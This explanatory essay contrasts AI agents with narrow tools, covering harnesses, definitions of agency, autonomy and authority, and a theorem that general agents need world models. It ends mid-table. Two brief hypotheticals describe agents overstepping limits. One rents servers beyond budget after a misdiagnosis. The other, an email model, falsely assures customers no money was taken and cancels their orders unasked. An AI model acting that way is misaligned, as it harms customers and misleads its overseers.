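# What distinguishes AI agents that understand their world from narrow software tools

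## Tools, workflows and agents: the basic difference

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment, chooses an action in pursuit of a goal, and takes the result into account. Most software works differently. A narrow tool, such as a spell-checker or a program that resizes photographs, performs one specified operation when a person or another program calls it, and does not choose what to do next. Researchers have studied agents for decades, but the flexible ones mostly worked in a single domain that engineers had described beforehand. Language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of text that can produce both prose and commands, have loosened that restriction. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) summarizes how agents differ from ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues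 a goal".

Workflows lie between narrow tools and agents. A workflow is a sequence of steps that a programmer has fixed in advance, even if a language model carries out some of them. According to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from the company that develops the Claude language models, some customers also call systems that follow a prescribed workflow "agents".

### A checkout that stops working

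In a hypothetical online shop, a program called the checkout service runs when a customer presses "pay". It charges the card through an outside payment company, then saves the order in a database. Saving an order requires a free database connection, and a setting caps how many connections the service can hold open at once across all its servers. At 2 p.m., an engineer publishes a configuration change that lowers the cap from 50 to 5.

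Nothing goes wrong at first, because five connections are enough for a quiet afternoon. When traffic rises around six, requests queue for a connection and many time out. Customers see an error page, some after they have paid. The log fills with "payment step timed out" because the service counts saving the order as part of the payment step. The most visible symptom therefore suggests a fault at the payment company, which is working normally.

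We can compare four systems that the shop might use. The first is an alarm that messages the engineer on call when the share of failed checkouts passes a threshold, say 5 per cent over five minutes. It does nothing else, and its message would be the same if a severed cable had caused the failures.

A restart script runs whenever the alarm fires. Restarting the checkout service empties the queue, so orders go through for a few minutes. Then the queue fills, the alarm fires and the script restarts the service again. This can go on all night, and every restart cuts off customers who are halfway through paying. (For some other faults, such as a program that slowly uses up its memory, a restart is a sensible response, which is why people write these scripts.)

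In the workflow, the alarm triggers code that fetches the last fifteen minutes of the checkout log, has a language model summarize them, and posts the summary in the engineers' chat. The summary may reduce thousands of lines to a paragraph and suggest that somebody look at recent configuration changes. But no step of the workflow fetches those changes, and the run ends once the summary is posted.

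The agent gets an instruction, "restore checkout", and a set of permitted tool calls, meaning uses of outside software. It may read logs and measurements, list recent changes, edit the configuration, restart a service and place a test order. A successful run might go like this. The agent reads the log and finds the timeouts. It checks the payment company's status page, which shows no trouble, so the obvious explanation, a fault at that company, becomes less likely. It then checks what the stuck requests are waiting for and finds all five database connections busy. In the list of the day's changes, it finds the lowered cap. The agent puts the cap back to 50, restarts the service to apply the change, places a test order, watches the failure rate for ten minutes and reports to the engineer.

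A narrow tool could do each of these steps. But nobody wrote down the sequence beforehand, especially the change of direction after the status page showed no problems. An agent that is free to choose its own steps can also choose bad ones. Foster describes an agent that monitors a cloud deployment and, when it detects an anomaly, may run diagnostic software, roll back changes or rent more computing resources. In that scenario, the bill becomes visible only after it has exceeded the budget. In the shop, an agent that mistook the timeouts for a shortage of servers could rent twenty more and leave the cap at 5.

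### Who determines the next step

The workflow and the agent may contain the same language model, but Anthropic distinguishes them by what is in control. In a workflow, code written in advance directs the model and its tool calls, whereas in an agent the model directs its own process. A workflow can still branch. Its programmer might have a language model sort incidents into payment, database and network trouble, and attach a different procedure to each. Tonight's incident would probably be misclassified as payment trouble, and it would stay in that branch unless the programmer had foreseen the mistake.

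Tools, workflows and agents differ by degree. Foster arranges systems on a continuum from fixed procedures, through procedures with adjustable parameters and planners, to systems that generate open-ended courses of action while they run. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar range for systems built on language models. At one end, surrounding software performs every critical step and the language model fills in templates. At the other, the language model handles everything, including submitting the result. In the middle, software does the mechanical work and leaves the language model one decision, such as whether to retry or skip after a fault. For example, code could gather all the evidence and ask a language model only to choose between a restart and a rollback. Whether such a system counts as an agent depends on a definition that researchers dispute,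 so it is usually more informative to list which decisions the language model makes.

Anthropic recommends the simplest design that works. It suggests workflows for well-defined tasks, where they are predictable and consistent, and agents for open-ended problems that take an unpredictable number of steps. Agents cost more, and an early error can compound through later steps.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, turn the question of when interaction is worth having into an inequality. Let *R*\* be the best expected success that any interactive policy can reach on a task, and *R*₁ the best that any single pass over the initial input can reach. The task is "agentic" if

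(*R*\* − *R*₁) / *R*\* > δ,

where δ is a threshold that depends on the task. If the best interactive system would succeed nine times in ten and the best single pass three times in ten, the left-hand side is two thirds. The checkout incident plausibly qualifies, because the decisive fact (the changed cap) is missing from the log that the workflow hands over, and the reason to go looking for it appears only after the payment company turns out to be healthy.

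The inequality depends on the input, though. If the programmer had included the day's changes along with the log, one pass might have been enough. An engineer can add that step to the workflow so that it is ready for this fault next time. The reason to use an agent is to handle faults that nobody has added a step for. Kim and colleagues also note that the boundary moves as language models improve, since a single pass may become enough for tasks that need interaction today.

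### The agent's loop

The successful run above repeats one cycle:

1. Observe. A log excerpt arrives.
2. Update. The agent adds to its record that checkouts fail at the payment step.
3. Choose. It selects a query to the payment company's status page.
4. Act. Software sends the query.
5. Observe the result. The healthy status goes into the record, and the cycle starts over from there.

Researchers call the rule behind the choice a policy. It maps the goal and everything observed so far to the next action:

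*a*ₜ = π(*g*, *h*ₜ), with *h*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *a*₂, …, *o*ₜ).

Here *g* is the goal, *o* is an observation, *a* is an action, and *h*ₜ is the history up to step *t*. After each action the environment returns a new observation, and the history grows by the pair (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁). With a language model, the policy usually assigns probabilities to several possible actions, so two runs from the same history can diverge.

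The formula needs a separate term for the goal. If the history stays the same but the instruction changes to "find out why checkout fails, but alter nothing", the same evidence should lead to a written explanation and no edit. The restart script has no such term because its designer's aim is written into the code, so changing the aim means rewriting the code.

History matters for a similar reason. The script's policy depends only on the latest alarm, π(*o*ₜ), so its tenth restart is as automatic as its first. An agent's history would contain the nine restarts that did not last. (Whether the agent makes good use of them is another matter.)

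The agent's history also differs from the state of the environment. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally separates the two by giving the environment a state and the agent only a signal that depends on it. The cap of 5 was part of the shop's state from two o'clock onwards, but it entered the agent's history hours later, when the agent asked for the list of changes. That request was worth making purely for the information, since it did not repair anything.

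This notation also covers simple devices, since one can write even the alarm as a policy. Foster therefore distinguishes agents by where their course of action comes from. An ordinary control program executes a policy that a developer wrote out, situation by situation, before deployment, whereas an agent generates its course of action after receiving the goal. Foster raises the obvious objection that a trained language model is also a fixed mathematical function, so in a sense its policy exists in advance too. He answers that nobody had to list the relevant behaviours or spell out how each action would change the environment. That seems right about the shop, where no one's code contains the sequence "check the status page, then the connections, then the changes".

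Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave language-model systems the familiar form of this loop in *ReAct*. They showed a language model a few hand-written examples in which reasoning alternated with actions and observations. Formally, they enlarged the set of available actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of all text. They called an item from *L* a thought. A thought, such as "The payment company is healthy, so check what the requests are waiting for", doesn't change the environment and only adds to the context for the next choice. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed the method's gains to the close resemblance between the examples and the test problems, not to the interleaving of thought and action, but the loop remained in use.

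*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a current example, OpenAI's programming agent Codex. The software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on permissions, details of the local environment and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the language model, which returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the software executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model returns a final message.

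In Codex, then, the "record" in step 2 of the loop is largely a growing text. A language model accepts only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so past a certain length Codex replaces the accumulated items with a shorter set that stands in for them. An agent four hours into an incident may therefore be working from a condensed version of its first hour.

### Language model, harness and environment

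In Bolin's account, other software runs every command for the language model. Engineers call this software the harness, and it also supplies the model's context, memory, tool calls, permissions and stopping rule. The environment is whatever the actions affect, which here means the shop's servers, its database and the payment company's systems. Zhang and colleagues divide the harness's work into six functions, which the shop's agent would need in roughly this form.

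| Function | What the harness does | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Converts raw output into usable text | Reduces 40,000 log lines to the distinct errors |
| Context | Selects instructions, history and tool descriptions for the next query | Keeps "restore checkout" and the status-page result in the prompt |
| Control | Handles retries, recovery, delegation and stopping | Queries again after a malformed command |
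| Act | Turns the language model's output into an operation | Runs the command that lists the day's changes |
| Update | Stores memory and files between steps | Saves a copy of the old configuration |
| Govern | Enforces permissions, budgets and checks | Blocks refunds; requires approval for a restart |

It follows that the policy π is not the language model by itself. The harness builds a context from the goal and the history, the language model produces an output from that context, and the harness turns the output into an action, or refuses to:

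π(*g*, *h*) = Act(*M*(Context(*g*, *h*))),

with *M* for the language model. Change any of the three functions and the policy changes. Suppose the harness passes on only the first 200 lines of any output, and the line about busy connections is line 900. The language model will then pursue the payment company for as long as the harness lets it, and a test would record a failure. With a different filter, the same language model might solve the case in six steps. The reverse also happens. A harness that automatically rolls back the latest change whenever checkout fails would make a strong and a weak language model look equally good.

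For this reason, a test score applies to the configured system. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) define an agent as a language model together with its harness. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) add the environment and the user or institution that delegates the task. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) concludes that a published score should come with the language model's version, the harness's identity, the tool-call permissions, the retry and timeout rules, and the execution environment.

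Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, go further and argue that the choice of harness often affects results more than the choice of language model. They limit this claim to long tasks and language models of comparable strength, and an experiment that varied both the harness and the model could refute it. The case for disclosing the harness does not depend on this claim. They also attribute adaptation and error recovery to the harness alone. This is hard to reconcile with the shop example, in which the harness delivers the healthy status page but the language model still has to produce a different next step in response.

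The environment also matters to scoring because it holds the evidence of success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked the flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, an agent that reports "checkout is restored" has succeeded only if orders are arriving in the shop's database again.

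### Five capabilities

The loop alone does not guarantee progress. An agent could repeat it fifty times, restarting the service each time. Whether the agent makes progress depends on five capabilities.

A world model is information that a system can use to predict what will happen if it takes a given action in a given state, though researchers disagree about what counts as having one. In the shop, an agent with a world model could predict that a restart would ease the queue for a few minutes before it built up again, rather than learning this from customers' failed payments.

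**Planning** means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. Restoring the cap requires a restart, which interrupts customers. An agent that plans would save the old configuration, change the setting, restart the servers one at a time, and then place the test order.

**Diagnosis**, also called root cause analysis, identifies the fault that explains the symptoms. Here it has to trace "payment step timed out" to a database setting, even though the payment company appears to be at fault. Without diagnosis, a planner would produce a sequence of steps to fix the wrong fault.

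**Repair** is an intervention that removes the fault or restores service, together with a check that it did. The check is easy to skip. An agent that edits the cap but forgets the restart has only changed a file. Even after the new setting takes effect, the customers who paid and have no order still need to be dealt with.

**Delegation** would let the agent assign those customers to a second agent while it keeps watching the failure rate. Delegating means handing over a task together with the authority to carry it out, and Foster stresses the difference between what an agent is able to do and what it is allowed to do. The second agent might hold a credential that technically lets it issue refunds. But if the engineer has authorised it only to compare payments with orders, it may only produce a list of names and amounts, and somebody else has to approve the refunds.

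## How agency is defined and tested

Researchers have never agreed on what makes something an agent. In 1995 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned that the word might become a "noise term". Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that this has now happened. The disagreements are easiest to see on particular systems, and four of them do most of the work:

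- a thermostat that turns a heater on below 20 °C and off above it
- a chess engine, which takes a position, searches possible continuations and returns a move
- a chatbot, meaning here a language model that answers in text and makes no tool calls
- a coding agent, which reads a program's files, edits them and runs tests until the tests pass

### Perceiving and acting

The broadest definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) restates it as anything that can perceive its environment through sensors and act in it through effectors. All four systems qualify if reading typed text counts as perceiving and printing text counts as acting. This breadth suits a textbook that has to cover both robots and software, but it is less useful to a shop owner who wants to tell an agent from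 an alarm.

To distinguish agents from ordinary programs, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser proposed in 1996 that an agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. This excludes a payroll program, because one month's payslips do not normally change what the program reads the next month. A thermostat meets the definition because it controls the heater, which changes the temperature it later senses. Franklin and Graesser accepted this and placed the thermostat at the low end of the range of agents. Critics object that a definition that includes thermostats is too broad to capture what makes agents worth distinguishing from other systems.

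If the phrase "its own agenda" excludes the thermostat because a householder chose the 20 degrees, it also excludes the coding agent, because a developer chose its task. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) avoids this problem by accepting goals of any origin. It defines an agent as a distinguished entity within a larger system that exhibits perception, action and goal-directedness. Stronger definitions, common in work on living organisms, require the goals to be in some way the agent's own.

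### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Philosophers have more often defined agency by what produces an action. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, follow Donald Davidson, who held that an agent's beliefs and desires both cause its actions and make sense of them. For example, someone turns on the light to get to the fridge because she wants to eat and believes that the fridge is in the kitchen. Without that desire or belief, her action would be puzzling.

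Michael Bratman added intentions, which he distinguished from strong desires. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) explains that an intention is a commitment that constrains later deliberation. A coding agent that has decided to repair a date parser, and avoids edits that would conflict with the repair, behaves as though it had an intention. A chess engine that analyses every position afresh has no such commitment, so it may begin an attack and abandon it one move later.

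Wooldridge and Jennings brought both traditions into computing. Their weak notion of agency requires autonomy, the ability to communicate, timely reactions to the environment, and initiative in pursuit of goals. The coding agent meets all four requirements, while the chatbot communicates and reacts but shows little initiative, and the thermostat only reacts. The strong notion adds states such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. According to Wilson and colleagues, AI researchers mostly inherited the weak notion.

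Applying the strong notion of agency requires a way to tell whether software has beliefs. Daniel Dennett proposed testing this by taking the "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. A system that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system (Dennett, quoted in List, 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*).

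Saying that the thermostat believes the room is at 17 degrees and wants it at 20 predicts its behavior no better than saying that its contact closes below 20. Nobody can follow the millions of positions the chess engine examines, but we can roughly predict its next move by saying that it wants to win and its opponent's queen is undefended. The engine therefore ranks far above the thermostat by Dennett's criterion, even though each does a single job.

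The chatbot is harder to classify. List discusses the objection that a language model may answer the same question differently for different users, which suggests that no stable belief lies behind the answers. Following Levinstein and Herrmann, he replies that belief-like states could develop in training because they help predict text, and that whether they have is largely an empirical question. The coding agent can at least be checked in practice. If it is editing the date parser because it represents the parser as faulty, it should stop when a test shows that the parser is not at fault.

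### A causal test

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, build a definition out of this kind of check. For them, a system is an agent if it would change its policy once its actions began to have different effects. Their simplest example is a mouse on ice, standing between two squares. It moves in the direction it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

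*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and choosing left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes *q* to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. Compare a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as any plug, but if someone widens the pipe the rock stays as it was.

The formal version has two kinds of variables. Ordinary variables record what happens, such as the mouse's choice and its position. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on its causes. The mouse's decision rule is the mechanism of its choice, and *p* is the mechanism of its position. The experimenter changes one mechanism, holds all the others except the decision rule fixed, and checks whether the decision rule changes.

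For the thermostat, let *D* be its signal to the heater and *X* the temperature that follows, with *D̃* and *X̃* as their mechanisms. The test is whether

P(*D̃* | do(*X̃* = "on" heats)) ≠ P(*D̃* | do(*X̃* = "on" cools)),

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the mechanism instead of merely observing it. The experiment runs as follows.

1. The room is at 17 degrees. The thermostat signals "on", the room warms to 20, and the thermostat signals "off".
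2. An engineer alters the heater so that "on" now cools the room.
3. The room is at 17 degrees again. The thermostat signals "on" and the temperature falls to 16. Because 16 is below 20, the signal stays on, and the room gets colder still.
4. The rule is still "on below 20", exactly as it was before the alteration. The two probabilities are equal, so the thermostat is not an agent.

The result changes if the experiment includes the people who made the thermostat. If they had known about the altered heater, they would probably have wired the device to switch on above 20 degrees. The thermostat and its design process do adapt when taken together, so the combined system counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight because simple devices often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

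A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's ends from its means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, its decision rule would stop responding to how slippery the ice was, because its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese.

The chess engine's result depends on where its programmers put the rules. If knights began to move like bishops, an engine with the old moves written into its code would keep planning with them and fail, as the thermostat did. An engine that takes the rules as an input would search with the new ones and play differently.

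Kenton and colleagues expected policies learned by trial and error to fail the test in general, because such a policy stays fixed after training unless it is retrained. Language models complicate this. A coding agent's network is also fixed while it works, but if the command "deploy" started to remove the latest version of a program instead of publishing it, the agent could read the output, see what happened and use another command. Its policy would be unchanged as a function of the goal and the entire history, but its rule for what to do the next time it has to publish something would be different. Even the chatbot will usually change its answers when told that its reader is a program that accepts only numerals, though it has few ways of finding this out unless someone mentions it.

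The mathematical guarantee behind the test also depends on strong assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available rule and can respond to what the experimenter changes. An agent that chooses poorly might therefore fail the test. The method also has trouble counting agents. In one example, it treats a human and a robot assistant who share a goal as a single agent. Even so, *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the basic idea in its notion of "functional agency", which leaves aside whether the system experiences anything.

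### Does agency depend on the observer?

The coding agent passed or failed the causal test depending on what counted as its policy. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that all judgements of agency depend on choices of this kind. The paper starts from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. It argues that to apply any of these conditions, an observer must make a choice that the system itself does not determine.

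We can draw a coding agent's boundary around its language model alone or around the model and its harness, just as we can include or leave out the stick in a person's hand when we draw that person's boundary. Whether a system originates its actions also depends on which variables we put in the causal diagram. Kenton and colleagues concede this. In one of their examples, a learning system has one component that picks actions and another that scores them. A detailed diagram of that system contains two agents, while a coarser diagram contains only one.

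Having a goal is a poor test of agency, because every behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can be described as aiming for 20 degrees, and a rock as aiming to roll downhill. Mathematically, if the reward is zero in every situation, every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal, so any behaviour is consistent with pursuing that reward. As for adaptation, a fixed table of inputs and outputs adapts if any change of output counts, but not if we take into account that the same input always produces the same output.

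Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and acknowledge that they have no formal proof. They also leave open how to choose a frame.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that agency would then be a property of a perspective and not of the system. They look for a necessary condition for agency inside the system and sort systems into three classes. Class I systems react without memory. Class II systems have memory but transform their inputs by a fixed rule. Class III systems change this rule through their own activity, and only they can be agents.

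This probably does not get rid of the observer. The paper lists on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, though "bang-bang" is another name for on/off control. The coding agent raises the same difficulty, because someone still has to decide whether its growing history is memory or part of the rule that handles the next input. If the history is memory, a fixed network processes it and the agent belongs to Class II. If it is part of the rule, the rule keeps changing and the agent belongs to Class III.

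List has a more promising answer. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett used it to define agency. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that somebody can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to. On List's view, when two observers disagree about whether a system is an agent, one of them can be wrong.

One can also accept that agency depends on a frame of reference without concluding that it is merely subjective. Speed depends on a frame too, yet people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. Suppose the shop's engineers draw the boundary around the language model and its harness, take "restore checkout" as the goal, and count changes of course within one incident. They can then test by experiment whether the system adapts. To show that agency is merely subjective, one would also have to show that no frame is better than another.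 Abel and colleagues do call the choices arbitrary, but they also suggest that predictive or explanatory power might select among frames. That criterion would rule out the rock's supposed goal, because we can predict the rock's behavior just as well from gravity alone.

### Agency by degrees

Rating a system on several dimensions can be more informative than a yes-or-no judgement of whether it is an agent. Bent still requires every agent to make a measurable and lasting difference to its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep a record of the environment's state between interactions. Systems that meet these requirements then receive a level (threshold, intermediate or advanced) on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal complexity, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy.

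Simple chatbots fall below the minimum for agency, and a thermostat would too, since it doesn't plan. Language models with tool calls are an edge case that depends on the implementation, though a coding agent that plans, edits files and keeps track of its test results has a good claim to qualify. A chess engine plans deeply but changes little beyond the board. A robot vacuum cleaner qualifies, with intermediate ratings for coherence and autonomy. Its lowest rating is for learning, because it cannot improve with experience. Accepting the vacuum cleaner seems inconsistent with the same paper's decision to exclude old-fashioned expert systems partly because they do not learn.

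*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, sets no such minimum. It describes an "agential profile" of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has little or none of each. A sponge larva has a low profile, since it cannot plan but can swim towards light and find a place to settle. The paper's example of a robot vacuum cleaner also has a low profile, though it learns by building a map of the room as it wanders. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, has a high degree of learning and autonomy within that one game. Image classifiers are not usually considered agents because they take no actions beyond prediction and categorization.

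Profiles do not always give a ranking. The chess engine plans better than the vacuum cleaner but learns less about its surroundings, and neither framework has a way to weigh planning against learning.

Wilson and colleagues propose a single number instead. "Empowerment" measures how much a system's actions can influence what it expects to observe:

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *O*),

where *I* is the information that actions *A* carry about later observations *O*, and the maximum is over all ways of distributing the actions. A broken thermostat whose signal does nothing would score 0 bits. A working one with two signals and two distinguishable results scores at most 1 bit per step, while a coding agent with 1,024 commands, each with its own recognizable result, could reach 10. In a simulated maze, the measure distinguished versions of an agent with zero, intermediate and high agency. But it captures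 how much a system could steer, and a program that issued those 1,024 commands at random would have the same room to steer as one that was fixing a bug.

### Capability, autonomy and authority

The shop cannot tell from a high capability score how closely to supervise an agent or what to let it do. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treat it as the developer's decision. The same system can run at any of five levels, which they name after the user's role. In the checkout incident, the levels might look like this.

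| User's role | What happens |
|---|---|
| Operator | The engineer leads the investigation and asks the agent to search the log |
| Collaborator | The engineer checks the payment company while the agent checks the database; the engineer can take over the agent's part |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the engineer whether a restart can wait until traffic drops |
| Approver | The agent works alone until it needs consent, for example to restart the service |
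| Observer | The agent restores checkout while the engineer watches |

An agent with a high level of autonomy may still be able to do very little. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator. Wilson and colleagues add that a single scale of autonomy hides differences between settings, since a robot that needs no help on a factory floor may need a lot of help in a crowded street.

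Zhu and Cai separate three things that people often conflate as autonomy, none of which measures how good the language model is. Delegated authority is what the system may change and with whose permission. It ranges from making recommendations, to taking reversible actions with approval, to making changes directly. Persistence over time ranges from a single response to recurring duties. Coupling to the environment ranges from a resettable simulation to live services and physical machinery.

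Suppose the shop has a small, cheap language model answering customers' emails. The manager has authorized it to issue refunds, cancel orders and write in the shop's name without asking anyone, to save staff time. On the evening of the failure, it finds "payment step timed out" in the log and infers that nobody has paid. It emails 300 customers to say that no money has left their accounts, which is false for many of them, and cancels their other open orders as a precaution.

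Meanwhile the engineer pastes the log and the day's changes into a chat with one of the strongest language models available. The model identifies the lowered connection cap within seconds. But it can't call tools and has no permission to change anything, so the cap stays at 5 until the engineer edits the configuration.

Zhu and Cai distinguish improvements in competence, in the range of available actions, and in assurance, by which they mean authorization, checking, containment and recovery. For example, giving an email assistant a better language model would reduce its mistakes without changing its authority. Connecting a strong model to servers would let it do more without making it better at diagnosing problems. In the systems they reviewed, the evidence for assurance was often the least direct.

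Authority also differs from control over the machinery. Ferreira separates a mandate, which entitles an agent to act for somebody, from ownership, which includes the power to shut the agent down. One party can grant the mandate while another owns the agent. If an outside vendor hosts the email system, the shop can revoke the system's mandate while the vendor's servers keep running.

### A working definition

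For comparing agents with narrow tools, an agent can be defined as a system that repeatedly observes, acts towards a goal and takes the result into account. This is close to Franklin and Graesser's definition, which admits a thermostat. To exclude the thermostat, "takes the result into account" must mean that evidence that an action is failing can lead the system to a different one. A thermostat fails this test because it would keep turning on a heater that cooled the room, whereas the coding agent can try something else when its "deploy" command misbehaves.

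Memory alone is not enough. Kagan and colleagues point out that modern thermostats use a more elaborate method, proportional-integral-derivative control, in which the output depends on the present error *e* (the gap between target and actual temperature), the accumulated past error and the rate of change:

*u*(*t*) = *K*ₚ*e*(*t*) + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t* + *K*𝒹 d*e*/d*t*.

If this thermostat is attached to the altered heater, the accumulated error makes it send a stronger signal in the wrong direction. A thermostat that detected the fall in temperature and reversed its signal would pass the test, though it would be a very narrow agent because it would only control the temperature of one house.

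Other cases are borderline. A chess engine that receives one position and returns one move is a narrow tool. Over a whole game it responds to each of its opponent's moves, but if it does not learn, it may lose the same way in the next game. A chatbot that suggests restarting a printer, is told this didn't help and then suggests checking the cable has changed its advice in response to evidence, though a person had to restart the printer. A workflow that leaves one decision to a language model gives it an agent's freedom only at that step.

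## Why pursuing many goals requires a world model

An agent can abandon a failing action without having foreseen the failure, because it only has to notice it. Researchers have long disputed whether capable agents also need an internal model that predicts the results of their actions. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that agents do not need such a model. He proposed that the world is its own best model, so a machine that keeps sensing and reacting could behave intelligently without learning an explicit representation of its surroundings.

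Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem proves much less than its name suggests. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpret this mapping from states to actions as a model of the environment. But the mapping may be constant, giving the same action in every state. Suppose a greenhouse keeps the steadiest temperature when its vent stays open in all weather. A vent nailed open is then a perfect regulator and would count as a model of the greenhouse, though nobody could use it to predict what closing the vent would do.

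### What counts as a world model

Richens and colleagues use a stricter definition. They describe an environment by its states, the available actions and the transition probabilities *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), each of which is the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. A world model is a set of estimates *P̂* of these probabilities with a bounded error:

|*P̂*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) − *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)| ≤ ε.

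In the shop, one entry might give a 95 per cent chance that a restart empties a full queue while leaving the cap at 5. Another might give the chance that an empty queue refills within ten minutes at that cap. Chaining the two entries leads to the prediction that a restart will help only briefly.

Other researchers use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and even policies among the things people call world models. Some researchers also apply the term to a representation of the present state alone, such as the positions of pieces on a board. The stricter sense is more useful for comparing agents with narrow tools, because an agent can know that the queue is full tonight without knowing what a restart would change.

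### Goals and failure rates

Richens and colleagues set out to prove that an agent can't be competent at a wide enough range of goals without a world model in this sense. If that is true, Brooks's view would be wrong for at least some agents. They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. They also assume that the agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other.

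A simple goal is to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals combine into sequences, and a sequence's depth is the number of sub-goals in it. "Eventually set the cap to 50, then eventually restart the service, then eventually see a test order succeed" has depth 3. A composite goal is a set of alternatives, such as completing that sequence or finding an engineer, and its depth is that of its longest alternative.

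The agent does not have to be perfect. It needs a failure rate of at most δ, which means that for every goal up to depth *n*

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible policy).

If the best possible policy would restore checkout 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 72 per cent of the time. This condition concerns only the agent's competence, not how it was built or trained or whether its preferences are rational.

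### How choices reveal probabilities

In the proof, an outsider offers the agent pairs of incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. Suppose a restart clears the shop's full queue with probability 0.7, and the outsider wants to infer this probability from the agent's choices.

1. The outsider gives the agent a composite goal about ten restarts, each made when the queue is full. Either the queue must clear at most *k* times, or it must clear more than *k* times.
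2. The agent's first action commits it to one alternative. If it starts with a restart, only "at most *k*" will count as success. If it starts by waiting, only "more than *k*" will.
3. The outsider notes the first action, then repeats the question with *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10.
4. At some *k*, the agent switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*". Dividing this *k* by ten gives the estimate.

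The agent cannot influence how often a restart works, so a competent agent has to commit to the more likely alternative. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution. If a restart works with probability 0.7, the chance of more than six successes is 0.65 and the chance of more than seven is 0.38. The best policy therefore switches at *k* = 7, which gives an estimate of 0.7.

An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong place, but the error is small. With δ = 0.4, it could choose "more than seven", because that option's chance of 0.38 is above 60 per cent of the better alternative's 0.62. The estimate would then be 0.8. It could not choose "more than eight", which has a chance of only 0.15.

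Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives all the transition probabilities. The outsider needs only the agent's choices. For each transition, the proof requires the agent to be competent at a small family of these either-or goals, not every goal up to depth *n*.

Richens and colleagues' theorem compares the estimates from this procedure with the environment's real probabilities. This addresses the concern that the procedure reads a world model into behavior that doesn't contain one, because an agent that chose at random would not satisfy the conditions that guarantee a match. Older theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, fit beliefs and preferences to an agent's choices, and Richens and colleagues note that this may be possible even for an agent that acts at random.

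### How accurate the world model must be

For a transition with true probability *P*, the theorem guarantees that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each trial uses two sub-goals (reach the state and act, then get the specified outcome), and the opening action adds one more. Ten restarts therefore make a goal of depth 21. With δ = 0.1, the bound gives these values:

| True probability *P* | Goal depth *n* | Trials | Largest possible error |
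|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 5 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 50 | 0.075 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 50 | 0.015 |

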